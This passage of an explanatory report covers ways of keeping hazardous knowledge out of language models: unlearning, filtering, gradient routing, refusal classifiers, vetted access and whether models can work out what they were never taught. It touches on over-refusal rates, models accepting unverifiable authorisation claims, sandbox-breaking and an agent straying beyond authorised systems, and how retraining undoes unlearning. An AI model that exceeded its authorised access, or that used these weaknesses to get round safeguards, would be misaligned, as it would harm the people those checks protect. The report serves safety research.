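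They released an unlearning method with the test. An early version of the paper calls it CUT, and it later became known as RMU, for representation misdirection for unlearning. It works on the model's activations, the numbers that pass from one layer to the next as the model reads. In simplified form, RMU adjusts the weights to reduce

‖*h*(restricted) − *c*u‖² + α‖*h*(retained) − *h*₀(retained)‖².

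Here *h* is the activation at a chosen layer, *h*₀ is the original model's activation for the same text, u is a fixed random direction, and *c* and α set the strength of the two parts. The first part pushes the activations on restricted text towards something meaningless, so the later layers receive no useful information. The second part keeps the activations on other text close to those of the original model.

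The results looked very good at the time. Scores on hazardous questions fell close to the level of random guessing, general ability declined only slightly, and the attacks the researchers tried did not recover the knowledge. Li and colleagues intended the method mainly for closed models, with an unrestricted version for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

### Suppressed or removed

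Later researchers found that unlearning had often hidden knowledge without removing it. Small amounts of further training brought much of it back, and it sometimes returned after routine changes not intended as attacks. Cloud and colleagues saw the same pattern when they compared methods on children's stories. Before retraining, RMU made a model worse at the restricted stories than any other method they tried. Brief retraining undid most of that effect, while data filtering was the most resistant to retraining.

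The formula for RMU suggests why. It rewards changing the activations at one layer but doesn't require erasing the weights that encode the facts. A small adjustment that disrupts the model's access to those weights satisfies the formula just as well, and is much easier for the training algorithm to find. Another small adjustment can then restore access. A model has no such access to restore if it never learned the field, or learned it only in weights that were then removed.

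Suppression may still help protect a closed model that users cannot retrain, as in Li and colleagues' original plan. It helps less if customers can fine-tune the model, unless the company repeats the unlearning afterwards.

Researchers still use WMDP and RMU as reference points. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) presents a new unlearning method that leaves two small models with lower scores than RMU does on WMDP's biology and cybersecurity questions, and slightly higher scores on a general test. Lower scores straight after unlearning are welcome, but RMU looked successful in 2024 on the same kind of evidence. The effort needed to recover the knowledge is a better guide to whether a method has removed anything.

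Unlearning can also remove too much. In *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2026) tried to make a model forget individual Wikipedia articles. Two standard unlearning methods destroyed related facts from other articles roughly as fast as facts found only in the target article.

Their alternative, NULLs, resembles gradient routing but separates knowledge by source instead of subject. Each of about six million articles gets a random selection of 100 neurons from a pool of 8,000. The selections overlap, but each neuron is active for only about one article in 80. A separate group of neurons is active for all text, so updates from other articles constantly disturb what it learns from any one article. The article's selected neurons get much less interference, so they learn the facts specific to that article first. When the researchers replaced an article's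 selection with that of the most similar article, the model lost most of the facts that appeared only in the original article and kept facts that also appeared elsewhere.

That behaviour suits a copyright claim, where the owner of one text wants its contents removed. It would fail for a dangerous field, because a fact that appears in many sources would survive the removal of any one of them. NULLs can also treat a group of related documents as a single source, and when used this way it resisted an attempt to restore knowledge of the Harry Potter books. But the developer must first identify the group, which is the same labelling problem that a filter has.

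### Filtering, routing and unlearning compared

The last row of the table uses Shilov and colleagues' Wikipedia experiment, because it subjected all three approaches to the same retraining.

| | Filtering | Gradient routing | Unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | One pretraining run for each combination of fields | One pretraining run, with some loss of efficiency (5 to 6 per cent for SGTM) | A short round of training on a finished model |
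| Flexibility | Fixed after pretraining | Fields can be switched on and off, but the developer must choose them before pretraining | Works on any existing model and any field, with a separate copy for each combination |
| Tolerance of label errors | Low: the model learns from whatever the filter misses | Higher: removable weights absorb much of what the labels miss, at least when errors are random | Can start from a small sample, if it is accurate |
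| Recovery cost for biology | 85 to 92 million tokens | 92 million tokens | 13 million tokens |

Routing best combines flexibility with resistance to retraining, but it has the smallest body of evidence, most of it from overlapping groups of researchers. Filtering is simpler and remains the safer choice for a developer who needs only one restricted model and has good labels. Unlearning's advantage is that it can be applied after pretraining. A developer who pretrained a model with modules for virology and nuclear physics, and only then discovered that it was good at codebreaking, would have no codebreaking module to delete. The developer could still try unlearning on the existing model, whereas filtering or routing would require pretraining again.

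GRAM's experiments covered codebreaking to some extent, since the cybersecurity module trained partly on cryptography papers. But the core's training data included general scientific papers from the same archive. Deleting the module would remove much of what the model had learned from papers labelled as cryptography, but leave any lattice theory or algebra it had learned from the others. The attack on HAWK relied on published mathematics of that kind.

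Skills gained after pretraining would also need routing. If a developer trained a GRAM model on mathematics problems with reinforcement learning, any resulting codebreaking skill would spread through the general weights unless the developer confined those updates too. Cloud and colleagues confined such updates in a very simple case. They trained an agent to move around a grid of 25 squares towards either of two targets, and routed what it learned about each target to a separate module. Switching to the module for the desired target then steered the agent towards it, even when the researchers had labelled only a small share of the training attempts. Every labelled attempt ended at one target or the other, but a single mathematics solution may use both ordinary algebra and a technique useful for codebreaking. The developer would have to decide which weights should learn from such a solution.

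## How do released models restrict a field?

Filtering and removable modules have worked well in small research models, but the safeguards that companies describe for their leading products mostly leave the knowledge in the model. These safeguards limit what the model answers and for whom.

### What developers say about training data

Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 runs to more than 200 pages, but its account of the training data covers filtering in one sentence, which mentions "several data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Deduplication removes repeated text, while classification could mean a filter for weapons research or one for spam. The sentence does not specify a field, so readers cannot tell whether the model was trained on the virology papers that its safeguards keep it from discussing. Anthropic had published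 an experiment with filtering out weapons knowledge a year earlier, so it is plausible that a product would use such a filter, but the system card does not confirm this. *Behold Mythos!*, an article on DeepLearning.AI's website about the previous pair of models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, lists their training data and methods as undisclosed.

Evo 2's developers were much more exact about what they left out of the genome model's training data. They named the excluded group, viruses that infect eukaryotes, so researchers could measure the omission's effect and how well retraining reversed it. Being exact is easier with genomes, which come labelled by organism. A company that sells a language model also has commercial reasons to keep its corpus secret, and may worry that a detailed list of omissions would help an attacker fill them. But naming a broad field such as virology would reveal very little.

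Anthropic has said more about its limits on AI research, a field unrelated to weapons. It released Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November 2026. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that the company limited the model's gains in some kinds of AI research during training, including improving the architecture of language models, to avoid speeding up AI development. Anthropic says the model performs about as well as Opus 5.5 in these areas and that related abilities, such as programming, did not suffer.

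This limits what the model learns. For Fable 5, by contrast, Anthropic had described a safeguard that passed requests about developing frontier language models to an Opus model. The newer limit should be harder to remove because it is in the weights, but a score measured at release does not show how much further training it would take to restore the missing skill.

### Refusals and classifiers

In refusal training, a developer fine-tunes the model on harmful requests paired with refusals and similar but harmless requests paired with helpful answers. The model has to learn the boundary between the two and apply it to requests that were not in the training data.

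A model may also decline a task for reasons unrelated to safety. In early runs, Mythos Preview gave up on finding a better attack on AES because it judged the problem too hard. The Decoder's *Anthropic says its Mythos model found vulnerabilities in cryptographic algorithms* reports that the model "initially refused", which sounds like a safeguard blocking legitimate research. Anyone who counts refusals needs to separate the two cases, because encouragement can help a model that underestimates its chances but should make no difference to a safeguard.

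A classifier is a separate program that screens the user's input, the model's output, or both. The developer can improve it without retraining the model. However, Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that a classifier has to work quickly, so it is sometimes less capable than the model it screens and may misjudge material that the model would interpret correctly.

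Fable 5.1's safeguard for cybersecurity combines two detectors:

1. A probe, which reads the model's internal activity, screens all traffic and flags anything related to cybersecurity.
2. A separate language model, trained as a classifier, examines the flagged conversations. Its judgement and the probe's together decide whether to block.
3. On most interfaces, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers the blocked request instead.

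This arrangement saves computation because the classifier, which needs more of it than the probe, runs on only part of the traffic. However, harmful requests that the probe misses never reach the classifier. If, for example, the probe flagged 99 per cent of harmful requests and the classifier blocked 95 per cent of those, together they would stop about 94 per cent of all harmful requests.

Anthropic trained the classifier on forbidden exchanges and on attacks that automated testers generated. It gave extra weight to long tasks in which the model acts on its own, because these make widespread abuse possible. The safeguards triggered consistently in every cybersecurity test the company ran, so it concludes that Fable 5.1 gives users no more help with cyberattacks than Opus 4.8 does. That conclusion holds only for requests that the detectors recognise. The detectors matter because, with safeguards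 off, the underlying model turned known Firefox crashes into working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, compared with 131 for Opus 5. Anthropic says getting past the safeguards is extremely difficult but not impossible.

Anthropic also had to decide which tasks to block. Any user can have Fable 5.1 look for flaws in source code, the form in which programmers write software. The model won't look for flaws in compiled software, the form that computers run, because attackers are more likely to need that. Anthropic concedes that some people have innocent reasons to ask for it.

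Harmful requests are rare, so most of a classifier's refusals can be mistakes, as with data filters. According to Wybitul, systems like Anthropic's earlier classifiers wrongly refuse about 0.5 per cent of queries, or 5,000 in every million. If 100 of those million were harmful (an invented figure) and the classifier caught them all, only about 2 per cent of its refusals would be correct.

*Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a post on the blog thezvi, complained that a "sometimes comically" broad range of biology questions sent users to the older model. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August 2026 Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85 per cent to reduce mistaken blocks, but still barred dual-use work such as virology and toxicology. In early testing, Fable 5.2 blocked about 60 per cent fewer cybersecurity requests and 40 per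 cent fewer biology requests than Fable 5.1. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2's classifiers still stop most biology research tasks, which then go to Opus 5.

Anthropic says the looser safeguards are as robust as the earlier ones. Counting blocked requests cannot confirm this, because the count falls both when a classifier stops blocking harmless requests and when it starts missing harmful ones. To tell the two apart, testers, preferably from outside Anthropic, need to try to obtain harmful answers.

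### Access for vetted users

Anthropic's trusted access began in April 2026, when the company decided not to release Mythos Preview generally because the model's abilities had increased so much, and instead gave it to a limited set of partners for defensive work. In June the US government restricted access to the next models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic launches new AI models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2*. The government lifted the limits on Fable 5 after Anthropic added classifiers that blocked more cybersecurity tasks, but access to Mythos 5 returned only for a smaller group.

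Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, released in September, have the same weights. Biologists could apply for access to Mythos through a verification programme, and Anthropic planned to add the model to a similar programme for cybersecurity. Business customers outside these programmes could still benefit from Mythos through Claude Security, a product that scans code for flaws and suggests repairs for a person to review. With this product, Anthropic controls the task the model performs instead of vetting each customer as a security specialist.

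OpenAI's programme, Trusted Access for Cyber, began in February 2026. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* (2026) describes how it works. Individuals verify their identity online, while companies apply through a representative. Approved users get fewer refusals in areas such as security education and responsible research on software flaws. Those who also establish that they work in cyber defence can apply for higher tiers. The highest tier gave access to GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 that OpenAI fine-tuned to refuse less and to analyse compiled software. So both companies reserve some work on compiled software for vetted users. OpenAI may impose limits where it cannot see how customers use the model, since an identity check is less useful if nobody can investigate afterwards.

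The companies at first disagreed about how many people to admit. In April OpenAI opened its programme to vetted government bodies at every level, including local offices. Its head of national security policy said that OpenAI should not be "the sole determinants of who gets access to our tools" (Gold, 2026, *OpenAI wants to put its most powerful model at all levels*). Anthropic argued that a slower, more controlled release would limit the arms race with hackers. A small programme has fewer accounts for an attacker to misuse, but it leaves out most of the organisations that need to repair their software.

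The difference has since narrowed. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September, and Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that only a small group of testers would get access to the model's full cyber abilities. In November OpenAI announced a specialised model, GPT-6 Cyber, and offered it first to a limited number of customers who test defences by attacking them. Meanwhile, Anthropic was giving more companies access to Mythos, in the United States and abroad.

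OpenAI claims that GPT-6 Cyber outperforms Astra on most cybersecurity tasks even when Astra does not refuse (Johnson, 2026, *OpenAI debuts GPT-6 Cyber, touting better performance — and safety guardrails*). If so, Astra lacks some of the specialised ability, in addition to refusing some requests. Someone who stole Astra's weights would then have a very capable model but not the specialised one, whereas someone who stole Fable's would have everything that Anthropic reserves for vetted users, because Fable and Mythos have the same weights.

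Checking customers does not control what the model does, so OpenAI trained GPT-6 Cyber partly on a simulation of the Hugging Face break-in, to teach it to stay within the systems a customer has authorised it to test. Johnson also reports extra identity requirements, more frequent check-ins with OpenAI during high-risk work, and additional monitoring for rule-breaking.

Distillation is another problem because it lets others copy some of Claude's abilities without its safeguards. Anthropic says its techniques in Fable 5.2 cut the data these copiers collected by 90 to 99 per cent. The remaining data could still be substantial if a copier was collecting a lot to begin with.

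### The same question from different people

Wybitul gives the example of a user asking which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine designer needs to know this, but someone who wants a virus to escape immunity might need it too. Their requests can be worded identically, so a classifier that uses only the text must block both requests or allow both. A model can prompt the user for a reason, but it usually can't check the reply. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 accepts unverifiable claims of authorisation somewhat more readily than Opus 5 does.

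*Navigating Dual-Use*, a 2024 article by the security company Irregular, adds three options to allowing or refusing a request: allow and monitor, allow after verification, and refuse and monitor. It suggests asking for verification mainly when a technique is advanced. Beginners' material is easy to find elsewhere, and the few experts mostly work for organisations that can vouch for them. A company might also refuse requests for an attack on a flaw that became public yesterday, but allow them for an old flaw that most users have repaired. Timing is a much less useful guide in cryptanalysis, because users may take years to replace a broken cipher.

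Wybitul proposes a complete verification system in which experts would divide a field into categories of knowledge, each requiring a suitable credential. In biology, basic knowledge would be open to everyone, protocols for the gene-editing method CRISPR would require proof of identity, and details of viral surface proteins would require a biosafety certificate. The identity check would cost less than $2 per user.

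The proposal looks like a clear gain for requests that a company would otherwise refuse, since it gives legitimate users a choice they did not have. But verification adds inconvenience where the company answers freely today. Wybitul estimates from Anthropic's usage data that a rule covering every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85 per cent of queries, but these would include most of what a virologist asks.

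A credential shows that someone has been trained or employed, which is only indirect evidence of their purpose. CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* reports that Anthropic blocked scientists who had used its models "in ways that could support biological weapons development". This doesn't establish that they intended to build a weapon. But a system that treats a scientific credential as sufficient could admit people with the skill to do harm, so the company would have to keep monitoring them after checking their credentials.

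### A module that triggers an identity check

Wybitul also proposes a way to detect restricted knowledge without relying on a weaker classifier. The developer would first unlearn the restricted fields, then train a new model to imitate the result. The new model would have a separate expert module for each field, and gradient routing would direct what it learned about that field into the module. When a user asked about virology, the system would work like this:

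1. The model starts to answer and activates its virology module.
2. A program outside the model detects the activation.
3. The program checks whether the user has the credential for virology.
4. If so, the answer continues. If not, the program stops it.

This approach is appealing because the detector is in the module that holds the knowledge. An answer produced without the module would not trigger the check, but it would also lack that knowledge.

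Wybitul calls this method "entirely theoretical" and reports no experiments. GRAM has since provided some evidence that a module can hold most of a field, but in GRAM the developer decides which modules are on. Wybitul's model would have to activate the right module by itself every time. The check would also miss any restricted knowledge that had leaked into the general weights or that the model could work out from them.

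### Token Inoculation

Lee, Han and Yun (2026), in *Mark, Don't Erase*, keep hazardous knowledge in the model instead of removing it. They think a model needs to know hazardous material well to refuse it precisely. Their method, Token Inoculation, trains the model to show this knowledge only after a special marker, which the operator controls.

The researchers, who work at the South Korean internet company NAVER, took finished models and first trained them further on 5,000 papers from WMDP's restricted biology collection and 10,000 ordinary documents. A program scored each sentence in the papers by whether its meaning was closer to manipulating pathogens or to clinical care, and put the marker before the most hazardous 40.5 per cent. The researchers then fine-tuned the models on 2,000 hazardous questions with the marker before each answer, and on 500 of the same questions with refusals and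 no marker. The marker is absent in normal use, so the model should refuse hazardous questions.

On WMDP's biology questions, the accuracy of the main model, which has 14 billion weights, fell from 79.2 to 17.9 per cent. The score can fall below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because a refusal counts as no answer. The model's average on biology, virology and non-scientific subjects in a general test fell only from 79.7 to 74.2 per cent. Ordinary refusal training reduced the WMDP score to 1.9 per cent, but the general average dropped to 47.9 per cent because the model also refused many harmless questions.

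The researchers also removed the answer options, so the models had to write their own answers. The virology questions in the table come from the general test and are harmless, though close to the hazardous field.

| Method | Hazardous: correct | Hazardous: refused | Hazardous: usable detail | Virology: correct | Virology: refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 42.7% | 0.5% | 45.0% | 34.3% | 0% |
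| Token Inoculation | 5.3% | 87.9% | 6.9% | 29.5% | 30.1% |
| Refusal training | 2.0% | 94.7% | 3.5% | 21.7% | 48.2% |
| RMU (unlearning) | 8.4% | 0.4% | 13.8% | 24.7% | 0% |

Token Inoculation preserved more harmless virology knowledge than the other methods, but the model still refused almost a third of harmless virology questions, which would frustrate a working virologist. Ordinary refusal training led to the smallest amount of hazardous detail in the answers, so a developer who cared only about preventing harm would choose it. These results come from one training run per method, and language models judged the answers.

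The RMU model answered most hazardous questions wrongly, yet 13.8 per cent of its responses contained details that at least one of three judging models rated as usable. A wrong answer may mislead an attacker, but it can also be partly right, which weakens the case for a model that guesses.

Lee and colleagues tested whether knowledge makes refusals more precise by varying the share of correct answers in the hazardous training examples from 30 to 100 per cent. Across 24 models, those that retained more hazardous knowledge tended to be better at refusing hazardous questions while answering harmless ones, with a moderate correlation of 0.54. This can be reconciled with Rathi and Radford's finding that a filtered model readily learned to refuse medical questions, because that model had to recognise medicine as a whole, and they doubted that it could tell one branch from another. A developer may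 therefore have to choose between removing a field and refusing precisely within it.

The main objection to Token Inoculation is that the model still contains the knowledge. Lee and colleagues assume that the company keeps the weights on its own servers, and they exclude attackers who have the weights. They say that the developer of an open-weight model would need additional defences that act on the weights. Theft of the weights would expose a closed model in the same way.

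Lee and colleagues also tried the method on cybersecurity, with similar results. Codebreaking would be harder because the method must distinguish hazardous sentences from harmless ones by their wording, and a lemma about lattice symmetries is worded the same in an attack as in a textbook.

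## Can a model work out what it was never taught?

A developer can filter a field out of the training data or delete the weights that hold it, but the model can still reason, and a good enough reasoner might rebuild the missing field from related fields. People first worked out every known dangerous technique without a textbook on it. The developer can't remove the reasoning too, because a model would reconstruct a dangerous technique with the same skills that make it useful for everything else.

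How serious this objection is depends on how entangled the restricted field is with the knowledge that the developer keeps. If the restricted field were a list of telephone numbers, a model without the list could only guess at them. If it followed from the retained field in a few short steps, deleting it would achieve almost nothing. Real fields fall somewhere in between, and a model could recover one in several ways:

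- by inferring a withheld fact from hints scattered through its training text
- by deriving a result from general principles
- by reading it in a source at hand, such as a document in the prompt or a web page

The easiest way for a model to get information it was never taught is to read it in the prompt, and no limit on training prevents this. EleutherAI's filtered models could answer restricted questions once the prompt contained the right abstract. Inference and derivation are harder for a developer to guard against, because there may be no suspicious document to block.

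### Inferring a fact from scattered hints

A filter that deletes every statement of a dangerous fact may leave indirect evidence of it, for instance in descriptions of standard laboratory procedures. *Connecting the Dots* (Treutlein, Choi and colleagues, 2024) showed that a language model can sometimes piece such evidence together during training.

In their main experiment, the researchers replaced the names of five cities (Paris, São Paulo, Tokyo, New York and Lagos) with labels such as "City 50337". They then fine-tuned GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, on distances and directions between the labelled cities and known ones. If City 50337 is 16,900 kilometres from Sydney, it lies somewhere on a huge circle. A second distance gives another circle, which crosses the first at two points, and a third distance shows which point is right. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres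 away and added small errors to the distances, so that the model could not match them with figures it had memorised. Each hidden city had about 5,000 examples, none of which gave its name.

The researchers then asked the model to identify City 50337, without giving any distances in the prompt or letting it reason in writing. Averaged over ten fine-tuned copies, it named the right city 56 per cent of the time. It could also use what it had inferred. When asked to choose a common food in the hidden city, with wrong options from neighbouring countries, it gave the right answer a probability of 57 per cent.

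Other tasks required the model to combine far more evidence. It takes at least 122 flips to distinguish a coin that lands heads 70 per cent of the time from one that lands heads 80 per cent of the time, at 90 per cent confidence. Each training example showed individual flips and never stated the odds. The researchers could tell which coin a fine-tuned copy had trained on in 22 of 24 cases by looking at the probabilities it later gave. In another task, the model saw inputs and outputs of simple functions such as x + 14, one pair at a time, and could often write down the function. It struggled with functions that combined multiplication and addition.

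GPT-3.5 did worse when it had up to 200 of the same examples in its prompt and had to answer immediately. This suggests it had worked out the hidden facts during training, rather than recalling the examples and solving the puzzle when asked. An overseer would have trouble noticing such an inference, because it would appear in neither the training documents nor the model's written reasoning.

The experiment was much easier than rebuilding virology would be. Its hints were plentiful and all of one kind, whereas hints about a pathogen would be sparse and mixed in with everything else on the web. Treutlein and colleagues thought the models of the time were unlikely to manage anything so complex. They also found that GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on all four tasks they gave to both, though the models may differ in more than size.

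*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) extends the finding by studying whether models use facts from earlier training to explain examples they meet later. It also cites evidence that a fine-tuned model can describe the behaviour its training is meant to produce. But no published study appears to have removed a hazardous field from a 2026 model's training data and measured how much the model infers from what remains. The nearest evidence comes from Maiwald and colleagues' protein models, where laboratory data on non-viral proteins restored some of the predictive accuracy that filtering had removed, which is much less than recovering a method.

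### What models derived in 2026

In mathematics, we can no longer assume that a language model will stay ignorant of a field it was never taught. A few years ago, one could argue that it would, because language models were poor at original work.

Some of the year's successes depended more on search than on insight. In July, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that Claude Fable had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, which held that functions of a certain kind can always be reversed. According to The Week's *Mathematicians are buzzing about AI’s solution to a math mystery*, the mathematician Andrew Blumberg thought this was what one should expect of AI, because checking a great many formulas is hard for people but not for machines. A proof is a better test of whether a model can work out what it was never taught, because checking cases one by one cannot establish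 a claim about infinitely many of them.

In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported that an early version of Astra had produced new results on long-standing problems, including work in lattice cryptography. It is less clear how far the model had to go beyond what it had read. Experts told Scientific American that two of the most exciting results used ideas from recent papers without citing them properly. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) pointed out that OpenAI had not said how many other problems the model had failed to solve.

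On 6 October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts, in 372 groups of related results, from an unreleased model. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company had posed about 4,000 problems, and most of the results took an average of about three hours of ChatGPT Pro's computing. The model therefore failed on many problems, but that is little reassurance to a developer worried about codebreaking, because a codebreaker needs only one success and can make many three-hour attempts.

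Later that month, OpenAI announced that a model had disproved the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a widely held belief about how slow any method for solving certain problems must be. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026) quotes the company as saying this "re-opens questions" about the speed of such tasks. The hypothesis is the same kind of belief as the hardness assumption that protects RSA, though RSA does not depend on it.

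The November results were more striking still. On the 20th, Alpöge announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which he had found with Claude over about six weeks. On the 23rd, OpenAI and Anthropic published separate proofs that VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture from 1979 that certain quantities are easy to define but have no efficient calculation. (This is an example of AI mathematics ruling out a fast method, although it does not establish that any encryption system is safe.)

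A day later, OpenAI claimed new algorithms for two of the most common calculations in computing, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026). One multiplies matrices, which are tables of numbers, in a number of steps that grows like n^2.25 for n-by-n tables. Doubling n multiplies the work by about 4.8 once n is large enough, compared with 8 for the method taught in schools, whose steps grow like n^3. The other algorithm computes the Fourier transform, which splits a signal into its frequencies, in roughly n√(log n) steps instead of n log n. These two results are the closest parallel to a new attack on encryption, since an attack is also a faster way to do a calculation. No one has yet shown that either algorithm runs faster on real hardware.

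### Which of the proofs have been checked

A model that claims to have derived something may be wrong, so the record is only as reliable as the checking. Programs did much of that checking by verifying proofs written in Lean.

| Result | What programs have checked | Who ran or reported the check |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's 722 manuscripts | About 42% of the main results | OpenAI, which published the Lean proofs |
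| Riemann hypothesis | The whole proof, and its match with the standard statement | The Lean and Mathlib communities, and two university mathematicians separately |
| VP ≠ VNP, Anthropic's proof | The whole proof | An outside check with three programs, according to Root.cz |
| Matrix multiplication and Fourier transform | The main claims | OpenAI |

The October manuscripts have the weakest support. OpenAI withdrew three of them within a day because of a sign error and revised 14 others. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 in his own area and found seven relevant and only one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). The 42 per cent figure comes from Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026), which also reports that Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician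 at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones.

The Riemann proof has the strongest verification. It runs to about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, far too much for anyone to read. On 21 November, the maintainers of Lean and Mathlib, its library of existing mathematics, certified both the proof and the statement it proves. Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) explains that they ran several independent checkers on an inert copy, so that malicious code in the original files could not interfere. unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) reports that Sutherland's check confirmed that the main theorems rely only on Lean's three standard axioms. Michael Rubinstein of the University of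 Waterloo repeated the verification and found no errors, according to *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026). Alpöge does not yet understand every argument in the proof.

A program checks only the statement it receives, which may differ from the one in the accompanying paper. Anthropic makes this point in its notes on its VP ≠ VNP proof and adds that "No human mathematician has checked the proof", as NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* reports. In September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, with a Lean proof. A team led by Anders Hansen at Cambridge later showed that the Lean proof does not correspond to the written one, though Hansen thinks the Lean version is a correct solution.

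Even with these gaps, models have plainly derived important results that nobody taught them. Whether they could rebuild a field that a developer had removed is less clear, because these models had access to the mathematics nearest to their discoveries. In a note that thezvi quotes in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Alpöge describes the proof as a descendant of a known argument, and his timeline of the work starts with a result that OpenAI had announced on 6 October. He also chose the general approach, though he says Claude far outpaced him near the end. A model without that literature or guidance would have had much more to work out. But a problem that experts failed to solve for 167 years is presumably harder than most of the material in a codebreaking textbook.

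A model's ability to derive what it was never taught also complicates rules about which problems people may give it. Anthropic says an earlier result of Claude's about the Riemann zeta function was an unintended by-product of a request to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Even if a company forbids its staff to ask about encryption, a model working on a permitted problem in number theory might find something that helps to break it.

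### Why mathematics is harder to remove than virology

Much of what makes a biological protocol work has to be found by experiment. If a filter removed every paper on growing a certain virus, a model that knew general cell biology could still list the conditions that probably matter, such as cell type and temperature, but it could not work out the right values from general principles. The laws of physics presumably determine those values, but nobody can use them to calculate how a living cell behaves, so someone has to run the experiments or find a record of them. Related data can narrow the guesses, as it did in the protein models, so biology is entangled too, but even a model that reasoned well would eventually need a laboratory.

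A new algorithm has no such requirement. Factoring, the problem behind RSA, shows how far ordinary algebra can go. Take the number 1,649 and the identity taught in schools,

x² − y² = (x − y)(x + y).

Writing 1,649 as one square minus another therefore factors it. The search starts at 41, the first number whose square is larger than 1,649, and subtracts 1,649 from each square in turn until the remainder is also a square. That happens on the 17th try, since 57² − 1,649 = 1,600 = 40². The factors are 57 − 40 = 17 and 57 + 40 = 97.

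The search becomes much shorter if we also look for squares that differ by a multiple of 1,649, since any multiple may work.

1. Subtracting 1,649 from 41² leaves 32, and subtracting it from 43² leaves 200. Neither is a square.
2. Their product is a square, since 32 × 200 = 6,400 = 80².
3. So (41 × 43)² and 80² leave the same remainder on division by 1,649. As 41 × 43 = 1,763, which is 114 more than 1,649, the same is true of 114² and 80².
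4. The difference, 114² − 80² = 34 × 194, is therefore a multiple of 1,649. The largest number that divides both 34 and 1,649 is 17, which gives the factors again.

This required squares from only the first three numbers in the search instead of 17. The fastest published methods for factoring large numbers on ordinary computers are elaborate versions of the same idea. Even if a developer deleted every paper about those methods, the model would still have the identity, the notion of a remainder and whatever skill it has at combining the two.

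Removing papers on cryptanalysis might still slow a model down. It would lack the record of which ideas had worked, which had failed and which weaknesses were worth looking for, and getting from this example to a serious attack took many people decades. However, a public standard could still supply the description of a target system, and the training data would probably still include the kind of ordinary lattice research behind the attack on HAWK.

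A developer who wanted to go further would have to remove the algebra and number theory themselves. Engineers use matrices to analyse structures and circuits, and physicists use them throughout quantum mechanics. Removing this mathematics would prevent one misuse but leave the model of little use for science or engineering. A virology filter can leave most of biology intact, but it is hard to see where to draw a comparable boundary in mathematics.

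No published study appears to have tested this reasoning by training a capable model without cryptanalysis and measuring how long it took to rediscover a known attack. And if a hardness assumption is true, even a brilliant model will not find a fast method, because none exists.

Cryptographers disagree about how worried to be that AI will break encryption. After OpenAI's October release, Matthew Green argued that combining mathematical and hacking ability could produce an AI able to do so. Tom's Hardware's *AI causes uproar in mathematics as experts warn against sharing research* reports that Adam Back, another cryptographer, called such claims nonsense because success at some mathematics does not imply success at codebreaking. His reason was correct, but two months later OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed weaknesses in encryption now in use, which makes Green's concern harder to dismiss. The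 companies deny any immediate threat to the public.

It is also unclear how far the ability extends outside mathematics. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* raises the possibility that the intelligence needed for the Riemann hypothesis does not carry much beyond abstract subjects such as mathematics and programming. Yudkowsky, quoted by thezvi, expects the methods to make AI very good at "anything you can definitely test". Both views suggest that a model could work out codebreaking methods it was never taught, because a computer can test a proposed attack. This is less likely in virology as long as the test requires living cells.

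### Does filtering get better or worse as models grow?

Published experiments suggest that filtering becomes more effective as models grow, though one might expect the opposite if larger models reason better. Rathi and Radford's filtered models fell further behind unfiltered ones as size increased, and so did the models that Roland and colleagues trained with removable modules.

These experiments could not show what happens when a model derives the missing material, which is the part of the problem that matters most here, because none of the models was anywhere near able to prove a new theorem. The largest in either comparison had 5 billion weights. The experiments also measured how far a restricted model falls behind an unrestricted one of the same size, and that gap can widen even while the restricted model improves.

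There is less evidence on the other side. People at frontier AI companies have said informally that filtering disappointed them. One complaint is that filtering did not give enough assurance against misuse, and that this problem will grow as models do more of their own research with tools and rely less on what they learned in training. These reports deserve some weight because the people making them have worked with much larger models than outside researchers can afford to train. But the companies have not published the experiments, so outsiders cannot tell what failed.

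A crude list of forbidden words would probably do worse than a multi-stage filter. The reports do not show how much dangerous ability the model lost alongside how much neighbouring legitimate knowledge it lost, so the filter may have removed too little of the first or too much of the second. The company might have repaired some of the damage by replacing the deleted documents with harmless biology. It would also help to know whether the tests were multiple-choice questions or long practical tasks, and whether anyone trained a large model on filtered data or only extrapolated from smaller ones.

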